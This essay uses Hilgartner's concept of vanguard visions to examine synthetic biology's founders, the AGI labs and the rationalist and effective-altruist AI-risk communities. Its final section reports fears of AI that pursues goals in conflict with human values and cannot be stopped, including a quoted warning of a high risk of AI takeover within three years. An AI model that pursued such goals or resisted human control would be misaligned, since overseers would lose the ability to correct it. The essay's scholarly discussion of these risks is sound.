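# Hilgartner's vanguard visions and the promotion of advanced AI

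## Hilgartner's idea and the case of synthetic biology

A vanguard vision is a picture of a technological future that a small group promotes before wider society has accepted it. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner introduced the term in 2015, in a study of the engineers who launched synthetic biology, a field that tries to build living things from standard parts. Scholars have rarely applied it to advanced AI. The obvious candidates are the companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and the communities that have spent years warning about it. Whether the term fits them depends on what Hilgartner meant by it and how it applies to synthetic biology.

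The term belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Much of the field relies on the idea of co-production, which holds that people make knowledge and social order together, rather than first discovering facts and then adjusting society to them. For example, when a court rules on whether a company may patent an engineered organism, it decides in the same ruling what kind of thing the organism is, who owns it and who must pay to use it.

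### Imaginaries and vanguards

In 2009 the STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim extended co-production to ideas about the future. Comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, they defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on a shared idea of a social life that science and technology could bring about and that would support them. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) point out in *Shaping the future* that the new definition included corporations, social movements and professional societies as well as nations.

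The adjectives carry most of the meaning. "Collectively held" rules out a private dream. "Institutionally stabilized" means that laws, budgets, organisations and routines keep the vision going after its first promoters have left. "Publicly performed" means that people act it out where others can see, in speeches, demonstrations or a minister's funding announcement. ("Desirable" is the awkward one, since some groups describe a future in order to prevent it.)

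If an imaginary is by definition collective and stable, we need another term for what its promoters had ten years earlier. Hilgartner offers one in "Capturing the Imaginary: Vanguards, Visions and the Synthetic Biology Revolution", on pages 33 to 55 of *Science and Democracy*, which Hilgartner edited for Routledge with Clark Miller and Rob Hagendijk. Readers often link the chapter with *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a different book from the same year edited by Jasanoff and Kim, because Jasanoff uses Hilgartner's term there. Confusingly, Routledge's page for *Science and Democracy* lists a synthetic biology chapter under a different title, "Imagining the Unimaginable".

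Hilgartner's chapter defines sociotechnical vanguards as "relatively small collectives that formulate and act intentionally to realize" particular visions of the future that larger collectives, such as the nation, have yet to accept (quoted in Knopf, Frahm and Pfotenhauer, *How Neurotech Start-Ups Envision Ethical Futures*, 2023). A vanguard vision is the future such a group promotes. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) uses "vanguard vision" differently, to mean an authoritative projection by the people closest to a technology.

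Hilgartner's definition compares a small group with a bigger one, so whether a group counts as a vanguard depends on which bigger group is meant. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* grants that companies such as IBM and Apple, and campaigning organisations such as Greenpeace, can have their own imaginaries. A vision of the future may therefore be widely accepted inside a firm but a minority opinion in its country. The firm would then have an imaginary at its own level and still be a vanguard relative to the nation. Knopf and colleagues have already applied the term to companies, in their case start-ups that sell brain-sensing devices directly to consumers.

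### Making biology easy to engineer

Genetic engineers had been inserting single genes into organisms since the 1970s. In the late 1990s, a few American engineers began to think of the genetic code as a programming language and of DNA as a stock of components. Ginsberg (2017) describes in detail what they did next in *Better*. Ginsberg is a designer who worked with one of the founders for four years and had frustrating dealings with two of the field's institutions, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

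The founder, Drew Endy, trained in civil and environmental engineering before taking a doctorate in biochemical engineering. In 1999 Endy and Adam Arkin wrote a white paper for DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposing standard biological parts. The proposal received no funding. In 2002 Endy joined the computer scientist Tom Knight at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They set up the Synthetic Biology Working Group with Randy Rettberg, who had worked at Apple and on the network that preceded the internet.

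They complained that evolution does not design organisms to be easy to understand or modify. One gene rarely corresponds to one function, and what a gene does depends on the cell around it. The group proposed to build simpler systems instead of mastering this complexity, using practices from engineering and computing. The most visible was standardisation. In 2003 Knight published a standard for interchangeable pieces of DNA, called BioBricks, with Lego bricks pictured on the cover. Another was abstraction, which meant that someone assembling a device from parts should not need to know the DNA sequence inside them, much as a programmer can ignore the transistors. Endy also wanted to separate design from fabrication so that people could specialise in one or the other, as architects and contractors do.

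Harvard Magazine's *Harvard scholars explore transforming biology into an engineering discipline* gives an example of how this was supposed to work. Some BioBricks detect a chemical such as arsenic, and others set how much of it will switch a gene on. Combining these with a gene that produces colour should result in a microbe that changes colour when a toxin is present.

The group worked hard to show this future to other people. In 2005 *Nature* printed Endy's manifesto, "Foundations for Engineering Biology", alongside a comic in which a boy in goggles and a tool belt pulls a green creature out of a pool and imagines it working for us. Endy told an audience in 2011 that engineers would like to make some of the comic's fantasies come true. The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *Drew Endy's Hollywood Dreams for Synthetic Biology* that, at a public lecture in San Francisco in 2014,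 Endy invoked Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak and said that the tools of the early days had been cruder than the first Apple computer. The Center is a critic of the field, but the comparison to a company whose success the audience knew about fits Hilgartner's argument that a vanguard vision is "more likely to gain traction" when its promoters tie it to things people already know.

The idea spread through student projects as well as speeches. In 2003 the MIT group ran a short class in which students tried to build a genetic blinker, a circuit that would switch itself on and off. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2014), Endy recalled that the teachers did not know how to teach the subject and hoped to learn by working with students. The next year Rettberg ran the class as a contest between five American universities. This became iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine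 competition, which went international in 2005 and by 2016 drew 300 teams from 42 countries. The teams help stock a shared Registry of Standard Biological Parts.

iGEM is also the best evidence that the group acted on purpose. Endy told Ginsberg that some early competitors presented their results and then refused to hand over their parts, and that the organisers responded by making sharing compulsory. Without deliberately built "dreams and cultures", Endy said, practice would slide back to the status quo. Co-production is easy to see here. A student who learned to assemble DNA at iGEM learned in the same summer that DNA parts should belong to everybody.

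### Rivals, critics and the British government

That last belief divided the field. Endy wanted the parts to be free, with patents covering only the assemblies people designed from them, and he founded the BioBricks Foundation in 2005 to defend the principle. The foundation later drew up a legal agreement under which contributors give up their intellectual property in a part, but few adopted it. Other synthetic biologists also looked to Silicon Valley, which had inspired Endy, but preferred its patents and start-up shares. Hilgartner sets the "imaginary of openness" against the "dystopia of excessive privatization", and Knopf and colleagues read the case as a struggle between vanguard visions with different ideas of the public good. A field can therefore contain several vanguards that share a technology but disagree about who should own it.

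Opposition also came from further away. ETC Group, an international civil society organisation, criticised the field in *Extreme Genetic Engineering* (2007). The anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who led the social research arm of the main American consortium, wrote in 2009 that the pioneers promised better living things but had largely not examined what "better" meant beyond efficiency. Rabinow quit the following year after a public quarrel with the consortium's leaders. Some biologists objected to the engineering approach, and a new centre at Warwick in England tried to base the field on biology instead.

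Even so, governments took it up. Marris and Calvert (2020), in *Science and Technology Studies in Policy*, describe how this happened in Britain, where both sat on the group that wrote the country's official roadmap for synthetic biology. The government's innovation agency had identified the field as one that could become a billion-pound industry within a decade. The group, led by Lionel Clarke of the oil company Shell, published the roadmap in 2012. In July 2013 the science minister, David Willetts, held up a copy at a conference in London while announcing new public money, and delegates tweeted that the total had reached £126 million. A few minutes earlier, two young women had handed out a pamphlet that showed Willetts, two leading synthetic biologists and the Shell logo in the tentacles of a monster.

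Calvert (2023), in *A Place for Science and Technology Studies*, puts British public investment in synthetic biology between 2008 and 2016 at about £300 million. In the United States, DARPA had not funded the 1999 white paper, but by 2011 it had a Biodesign project. Bensaude Vincent (2013), in *Between the possible and the actual*, reports that the project aimed to eliminate "the randomness of natural evolutionary advancement", which echoes Endy's complaint about evolution.

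Ministers and agencies adopted only part of what the MIT group had promoted. They took up the promise that biology could become an engineering discipline and linked it to economic growth, but they left out free access to the parts. By 2017, Ginsberg judged that openness had become the dissenting vision in an industrialised field. It is also doubtful how far the public accepted the promise of engineered biology. Marris and Calvert found that the roadmap group treated public acceptability as a key problem to solve, which suggests that its members did not think the public already shared their view.

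### When a vision becomes an imaginary

Synthetic biology helps to distinguish an individual's vision, a vanguard vision and an imaginary. The vision Endy and Arkin presented to DARPA in 1999 was still that of a couple of individuals. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society reserves the word imaginary for visions that "take hold in other minds" and that people have started working to make real. A vanguard vision is between the two, because a group has formed around it and is working on it, but the group is still small and the wider society has not adopted the vision.

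An expectation is narrower than any of these. The sociology of expectations, a neighbouring line of research, studies how claims about future technology attract money, people and support in the present. Researchers in this field define expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". One example is the claim that the price of synthesising DNA will keep falling. A vision includes a social order, such as a future in which students and hobbyists design organisms from free parts and no large company controls the supply. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen 2022) makes much the same distinction.

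Expectations can still be powerful. Marris and Calvert cite the semiconductor industry, where competing firms followed a common roadmap in which chips would keep improving at the rate known as Moore's law. The firms invested on that schedule, which helped make the forecast come true, but they didn't have to agree on what kind of society the chips were for.

Jasanoff's rule for the last step is that a vision becomes an imaginary only when a community adopts it. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, identifies an obvious weakness in this rule by asking who the collective is. Jasanoff doesn't specify how many people or which institutions must adopt the vision. If ministries and research funders are enough, synthetic biology was becoming an imaginary in Britain by 2013, but the evidence is much weaker if citizens have to share the vision. Anyone who applies the rule has to say which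 collective they mean.

Jasanoff also describes four phases in the life of an imaginary, and Hendriks and colleagues collect examples of them. In the first phase, origins, someone proposes a future that departs from the present order. Embedding ties the proposal to institutions, habits and equipment. IBM and Cisco embedded the "smart city" by telling a story in which cities were in crisis and technology would save them. Resistance comes from people who hold older visions or rival new ones. Extension spreads the imaginary to new places, usually with some changes. After the Second World War, for example, Austrians reworked the promise of nuclear energy to fit their view of their country as peaceful and neutral.

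The phases do not have to occur in that order. iGEM became international seven years before the British roadmap, and the argument over patents began while the founders were still building their institutions.

A vision also need not become an imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues reviewed 306 journal articles on imaginaries, published between 2011 and 2021, and concluded that the path from vision to imaginary is "neither automatic nor linear". Their evidence consists of many qualitative case studies, chosen by scholars who already found the concept useful, so it cannot be used to estimate how often visions become imaginaries. Fewer than ten of the articles deal with imaginaries of the past, so researchers have seldom followed a vision from its first promoters through to its adoption or abandonment.

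Negative emissions technologies remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, for example by burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon dioxide released. Christiansen and Carton (2021), in *What 'climate positive future'?*, analysed interviews and public documents and found several competing visions of these technologies in Sweden, with fairly high agreement on the bioenergy version. Hendriks and colleagues interpret some of these visions as having strong backing from technical experts and some policymakers but remaining "in an emergent state", because they lacked resonance in the wider society and a firm place in its institutions. Interviews and documents are better evidence about experts and officials than about everyone else, so the finding about the wider society is less secure. Still, the case suggests that a favourable policy document does not prove that a society has adopted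 a vision.

### Five questions for any candidate

The five questions below adapt Hilgartner's definition, which he did not set out as a checklist, so that it can be applied to other groups. The questions about size, purpose and prior acceptance follow the definition's wording, and the one about uptake follows from Jasanoff's rule. The question about foresight is based more loosely on the image in the word "vanguard", an advance party that sees the ground before the main army does, and on how Endy and Knight presented themselves, as people who had grasped what biology was about to become.

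1. **Is the group small?** It should be small compared with the collective that it wants to persuade. The working group at MIT plainly was. A field with thousands of student competitors is a harder call.
2. **Does it act on purpose to realise the vision?** Forecasting a future, or making money from it, is not enough. The compulsory sharing rule at iGEM is the kind of evidence to look for.
3. **Does it claim superior foresight?** Its members should present themselves as seeing where the technology is going before others do, whether or not they turn out to be right.
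4. **Was the vision unaccepted when the group took it up?** Dates matter here. A group that adopts a vision after governments have begun to pay for it is following, however bold its language.
5. **Has there been uptake since?** Uptake means adoption by people and institutions outside the group. A yes does not show that the group was never a vanguard, though it does raise the question of which parts of the vision the newcomers kept.

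## Whether the AGI labs are vanguards

The AGI labs are companies whose stated aim is to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In February 2026 Emilio Barkett of Columbia University applied Hilgartner's term to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Compulsory Imaginary*. The study is a close reading of two essays that the companies' chief executives posted on their personal websites within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. In "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words), Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast a leap in prosperity. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000 words), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described what could happen to disease, mental illness, poverty, democracy and work in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

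Barkett wanted texts of the same type and date by rivals with different styles. In the study, Altman comes across as a prophet and Amodei as a scientist. If their essays still work in the same way, personal style cannot fully explain the similarity.

### Four moves in two essays

Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays. One is the "self-exemption move", in which the writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Another is "teleological naturalization", which presents AGI as the next step in history rather than the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, and writes that the path to it is "paved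 with compute, energy, and human will".

In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a problem and immediately explains why it will not matter much. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that nobody can reach without the company, while hardly mentioning the company. Amodei ends his essay by hoping that "we" can "play some small role in making it real", where "we" could mean humanity or Anthropic. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in the essay. There are at least four, including the thanks to colleagues who read drafts, but that is still few for its length.

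Competing firms have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett infers that something about their position pushes both leaders towards the same argument. That position combines leading technology, a strong emphasis on safety, an audience of policymakers and claims about the fate of civilisation. Barkett does not say that every AI company would produce such an essay, and allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

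This inference is weaker than the close reading. OpenAI and Anthropic share more than their position, including a city and an industry, and two texts are not enough to determine which shared feature matters. That would require comparing them with a company in a different position. Barkett replies that no other firm is in exactly the same position, and considers the claim more modest for that reason. The lack of such a firm also means that no evidence could yet have contradicted the claim. Barkett lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for later research.

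Amodei's career suggests another explanation. He worked at OpenAI until 2020 and then founded Anthropic with former colleagues, so the two companies' cultures have a common origin. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* refers to "the small community of people who expected powerful AI" and cites a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular in the rationalist community, which has long been concerned about AI risk. People who have spent years in the same conversations may write alike whatever job they hold. If this shared background matters more than the job, an outsider hired to run an AGI lab should write a rather different essay, while an insider with no lab to run should write much the same one.

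There is broader evidence for OpenAI alone. In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) examined 44 texts, including congressional testimony, leaked emails, podcasts and magazine profiles. They concluded that OpenAI's leaders present AGI as inevitable and the company as its creator and gatekeeper. In 2023, for instance, Altman and two colleagues wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". The tone of inevitability therefore extends beyond one essay, though in these texts it relies heavily on threats, such as losing investment to China. A study of one company also cannot explain why two companies resemble each other.

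### Fundraising and hedging

The essays can be read more simply, as serving the companies' interests. When Altman's appeared, OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion, as TechSpot noted at the time. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease may make regulators more lenient. Barkett accepts this reading but calls it incomplete, because it takes the company's interests as given. Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes such an essay also helps to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's technological future, along with the interests that come with that role.

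But someone has that role only if readers grant it, and Barkett has no evidence about readers. Some journalists did not grant it. TechSpot reported the forecast alongside the fundraising. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), published two days after the essay, contrasted Altman's assurance that "we will solve the remaining problems" with the fact that AI still made things up and was very expensive to run.

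Amodei's caveats may also be just the ordinary hedging of a careful writer. Barkett replies that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it or opens up other possibilities, whereas Amodei's opening remarks leave the forecasts as large as they would have been without them. This is fair to the opening but less so to the rest. The caveats change little in the chapters on health, but they change the political forecast a good deal. Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy, and describes democracy's triumph as "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett reads "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase for a lasting democratic advantage, as a promise of permanence, but Amodei says only that it "could optimistically" follow if a difficult international strategy worked.

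### Closeness to the technology or lack of acceptance

Barkett defines a vanguard as the people closest to a technology, who announce its future and claim the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. Hilgartner's definition depends on whether the larger collective has accepted the vision yet. Barkett cites *Science and Democracy* as a whole, not Hilgartner's chapter in it.

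If every government and most citizens came to share Altman's vision, OpenAI would still be a vanguard by Barkett's definition for as long as it led the field, but not by Hilgartner's, because its vision would have become an imaginary. A campaign group that has never trained a model could be a vanguard by Hilgartner's definition but hardly by Barkett's.

Barkett has no data on readers and so treats the essays as an "imaginary-in-formation", a bid for acceptance that may fail. This is close to what Hilgartner means by a vanguard vision, although Barkett arrives at it through a limitation of the method rather than by definition.

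### When the vanguard is rich

The engineers who launched synthetic biology had little money and nothing to sell, so they had to win over students and funders before they could do much. A rich company can start building once it has persuaded its investors. One might therefore object that the AGI labs have become part of the establishment and are no longer a vanguard.

Hilgartner's definition does not mention wealth, however. A rich group can still want something that most people have not accepted, though its wealth changes what the label implies.

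Widespread use of generative AI makes it harder to recognise whether people have taken up the labs' vision. Millions were using the technology by the time Altman's essay appeared. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter has adopted a product, but may have no opinion about the Intelligence Age, or may dread it. BioBricks never had enough casual users to cause this confusion.

Accountability also becomes more pressing than it was for a working group at MIT, which needed no special forum because the public was free to ignore it. A government that promotes a technological future has to face voters and a private lab does not, yet Barkett argues that both can fix the terms in which everyone else imagines the future. Barkett wants forums in which the labs would have to appear as businesses with interests to defend, on equal terms with everyone else who has a stake.

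Knopf and colleagues found that neurotechnology start-ups deferred difficult ethical questions to a future in which their devices would work, and left present ones to regulators and scientific authorities. Altman's assurance about "the remaining problems" defers problems in a similar way. If a start-up is wrong about a headset that promises better sleep, its customers lose some money. A mistake by an AGI lab could affect far more people, since Altman and Amodei both expect their companies' technology to change everybody's life.

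The objection holds if a company becomes so powerful that ministries, banks and schools have to plan around its forecasts whether or not they believe them. Its vision would then have the stability of an imaginary without being collectively held, and Hilgartner's scheme has no term for that. Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, come closer when they describe digital imaginaries as "multiple, contested, commodified". "Commodified" here means that a vision of the future can also be something a company sells.

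### Promises with and without dates

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies a different concept, deep hype, to the same companies. Ordinary hype raises expectations quickly, makes investors afraid of missing a brief opportunity and often ends in disappointment. In deep hype, companies promise to transform civilisation at some undefined later time. Because this promise is difficult or impossible to check in the present, attention and investment can continue for much longer.

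On this account, uncertainty helps the promoters. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and where its value lies. Its effects on government, the economy, relations between states and human survival are equally uncertain. Stories fill the gaps. Belsunces Gonçalves calls them sociotechnical fictions, and people do not recognise them as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capital is central to the theory because venture investors make their money by backing things that do not yet exist.

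A company can fit both terms, because "deep hype" describes a kind of promise and the money behind it, while "vanguard" describes a group and its standing in society. Belsunces Gonçalves portrays AGI's champions as people who reject democratic regulation. This is somewhat at odds with Nieborg and colleagues' finding that OpenAI regularly asked governments for regulation, while trying to shape the rules in its own favour.

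Altman's 2024 forecast is a good example of deep hype. He said superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days", but that it might take longer (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, that is about five and a half to fourteen years.

A year later OpenAI became much more specific. In October 2025 Altman announced deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information reported the same prediction from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

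OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of their own. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

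An outsider could check the date but had to rely on OpenAI for the data and the verdict. Even so, OpenAI named a month only eleven months away, which does not fit deep hype's supposed reliance on unverifiable promises. Amodei's vision is also partly checkable. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the 2024 essay's definition of powerful AI, which includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and mathematicians can verify such proofs. There is no comparable test for the "renaissance of liberal democracy" that Amodei also hopes for. The dated goals are expectations in the narrow sense, claims about what a technology will be able to do. Deep hype better describes the social order that is supposed to follow.

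### The labs at their founding and in late 2026

Barkett does not compare the labs with Hilgartner's own wording, which would mean asking whether they were small, acted on purpose, claimed foresight and started before others had accepted the vision. Some of the answers have changed since the labs began.

The AGI labs all began small. Three people founded DeepMind in London in 2010, OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a handful of researchers, and Anthropic had seven co-founders in 2021. By late 2026 they were large organisations, but a small group can still run a large organisation. Anthropic's chief executive is still one of its founders, and a small body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to elect directors to its board. If Anthropic has a vanguard, it could therefore be a few people at the top rather than the whole staff. Their control of the company doesn't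 prove that they are a vanguard, since a few people also control plenty of technology companies that have no particular vision of society. Google DeepMind is different because Google has owned it since 2014 and its leaders need Google's support.

The labs also set out to build AGI, not merely to predict it. At OpenAI, that purpose has become harder to separate from business. Nieborg and colleagues describe how the mission of the original non-profit soon became the justification for a commercial arm, after which any new product could serve the mission, the revenue or both. Decisions that involve a sacrifice are more informative about OpenAI's purpose. After an incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further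 restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power for that model's reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restrictions reduced research less than the 59.2% fall suggests. OpenAI still says that its purpose is to build an automated AI researcher, although it adds that whether to go further should depend on human control and democratic choice.

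The labs still claim foresight, but the basis of the claim has shifted. In 2024 Amodei wrote that "most people are underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be", which is a claim to better judgement that anyone could dispute. By September 2026 OpenAI was saying that the public needed to know what was happening inside the leading labs, and was publishing figures from its own research staff to show it. This is a claim to see the future early because the labs are already using the newest systems. Outsiders will find it harder to dispute because they don't have the data.

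DeepMind has the best claim to be a vanguard if the test is how few people already accepted its vision. When it was founded in 2010, few serious researchers admitted to working on AGI. OpenAI began the year after Google bought DeepMind, so one very large company had already put money behind the idea. By the time Anthropic began, Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. Anthropic's founders were therefore not much of a vanguard relative to rich investors, who already supported their aim. They mainly added a greater emphasis on safety.

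The AGI labs probably were vanguards relative to everyone else. As late as October 2024, Amodei called his vision "not what almost anyone expects to happen in the next decade" and thought many would find it absurd. Promoters like to feel ahead of the crowd, so this is better evidence of how Amodei saw the public than of what the public thought. The labs' own writings also cannot show whether their vision is still a minority one in late 2026, because that depends on how governments and citizens have responded to it.

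## Rationalists and effective altruists as promoters of a warning

In 2000, ten years before DeepMind was founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to prepare for machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong attracted what became the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, developed partly among the same people and made AI risk one of its main causes. Both communities fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A very powerful AI might pursue goals that conflict with human values, and people might be unable to stop it. Researchers call the task of preventing such a conflict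 the alignment problem.

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) examine how this worry attracted money and staff. They compare AI safety, the effort to reduce such risks, with two other EA causes: tropical diseases and meat grown from animal cells. The AI part draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism (a movement to change the human condition through technology), plus 15 later interviews on AI safety. They use the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries but not Hilgartner's concept. The word "vanguard" appears once in their text, for a model of philanthropy led by visionary technologists. Calling rationalists and effective altruists a vanguard in Hilgartner's sense therefore goes further than their study does.

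EA donors could draw on existing experts in tropical diseases, even if the donors disagreed with them about which diseases counted as neglected. In AI safety, the main difficulty was producing the experts. A computer science professor told the interviewers that working on AI safety would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. A graduate student had doubted the arguments because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but he was persuaded after thinking about the moral value of future people.

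### How a sceptical funder changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. In early 2011 he interviewed staff of Yudkowsky's institute. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff listed "evangelism" among their activities, wanted academic publications partly for the prestige, and hoped one day to assemble a team to build a safe AGI.

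In the interview, Karnofsky (2011) accepted much of the argument. He agreed that "unfriendly" AI was an existential risk and that friendly AI, if somebody built it first, would be "astronomically beneficial". He held back because the people who should have been better placed to judge mostly ignored the institute. Taillandier and colleagues present this as a refusal to recommend a grant, but the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

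Karnofsky published the full refusal in May 2012, in a long post on LessWrong. Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool, which works out the options and shows them to a person. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but doesn't drive anyone along it. A far more intelligent tool might be just as passive, and much safer than an agent with carefully designed goals. Karnofsky and the institute's own staff also both rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny.

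At the time Karnofsky suspected that computer scientists had strong objections, perhaps this one, and weren't bothering to state them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explains how he gave up that suspicion. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have particular reasons to dismiss it. GiveWell began a brief investigation in January 2014. Later that year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it attracted a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use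 the tool argument against the book.

Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the hidden objections did not exist. Taillandier and colleagues credit Bostrom's book and an open letter that followed the conference. The book did matter most, but Karnofsky thought the letter was too broadly worded to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

He now concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise. The experts' silence had counted heavily against the institute as long as he assumed that somebody was qualified to judge it. If nobody was, the silence meant little, and the people who had thought most about the problem were Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

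Karnofsky changed his mind after his prediction failed, which is to his credit. But the change gave a lot of authority to the community that had issued the warning. He found the critics of *Superintelligence* unconvincing by his own judgement, after years of saying that he was not qualified to judge. He also resolved to give more weight to arguments attracting attention among effective altruists. A vanguard is early by definition, and having been early is the best credential available where nobody counts as an expert.

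### Paying for a field

Two of MIRI's funders valued it more for its warning than for its technical work. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy had asked its technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess recent papers, and judged the total output to be about what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought that MIRI's manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It made the grant partly because MIRI had been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a MIRI donor, had said in a 2011 phone call that pointing out the problem was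 "by far" MIRI's most important contribution (transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Later grants listed by Open Philanthropy brought MIRI's total to about $14.6 million by 2020, close to the $14 million that Taillandier and colleagues give. They also report $211 million for Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley between 2016 and 2023, but the funder's own records do not support that figure. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists $5,555,550 for the centre's launch. Good Ventures, the foundation associated with Open Philanthropy, lists another $200,000 in 2019, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 in 2021, bringing the total to $17.7 million. Indirect support through a local charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, adds a little over $2 million. A misplaced decimal point may explain the discrepancy.

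The largest early grant went to an organisation that was building AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and to raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

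Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that the two organisations were mainly giving each other their approval, and wrote that the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman also posted the criticism on LessWrong, where many of the people concerned could read it. The grant makes it difficult to treat the people who warned about AGI and the people who were building it as two separate vanguards, because in 2017 some of them were the same people.

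The communities also built the field by cheaper methods. They ran web forums and career advice services, published forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive, wrote research papers and held prize competitions. These activities reinforced one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the advice of an EA website, join an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to EA causes, including AI safety, through the Future Fund, which closed the same year when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The network survived the loss of this major donor. By then its members were working in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

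### A feared future and a desirable one

In their early years, the rationalists and effective altruists who worried about AI met most of Hilgartner's definition at least as well as the AGI labs do. They were few, they worked deliberately to change what happened, and they took up the subject when, as Karnofsky recalls, most people he spoke to thought it "wacky" or "silly". Their vision fits less easily. A vanguard vision may grow into an imaginary, which Jasanoff defines as a vision of a desirable future, but these communities are known for a future they dread. In November 2026 Christiano, a well-known pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'" (November 2026).

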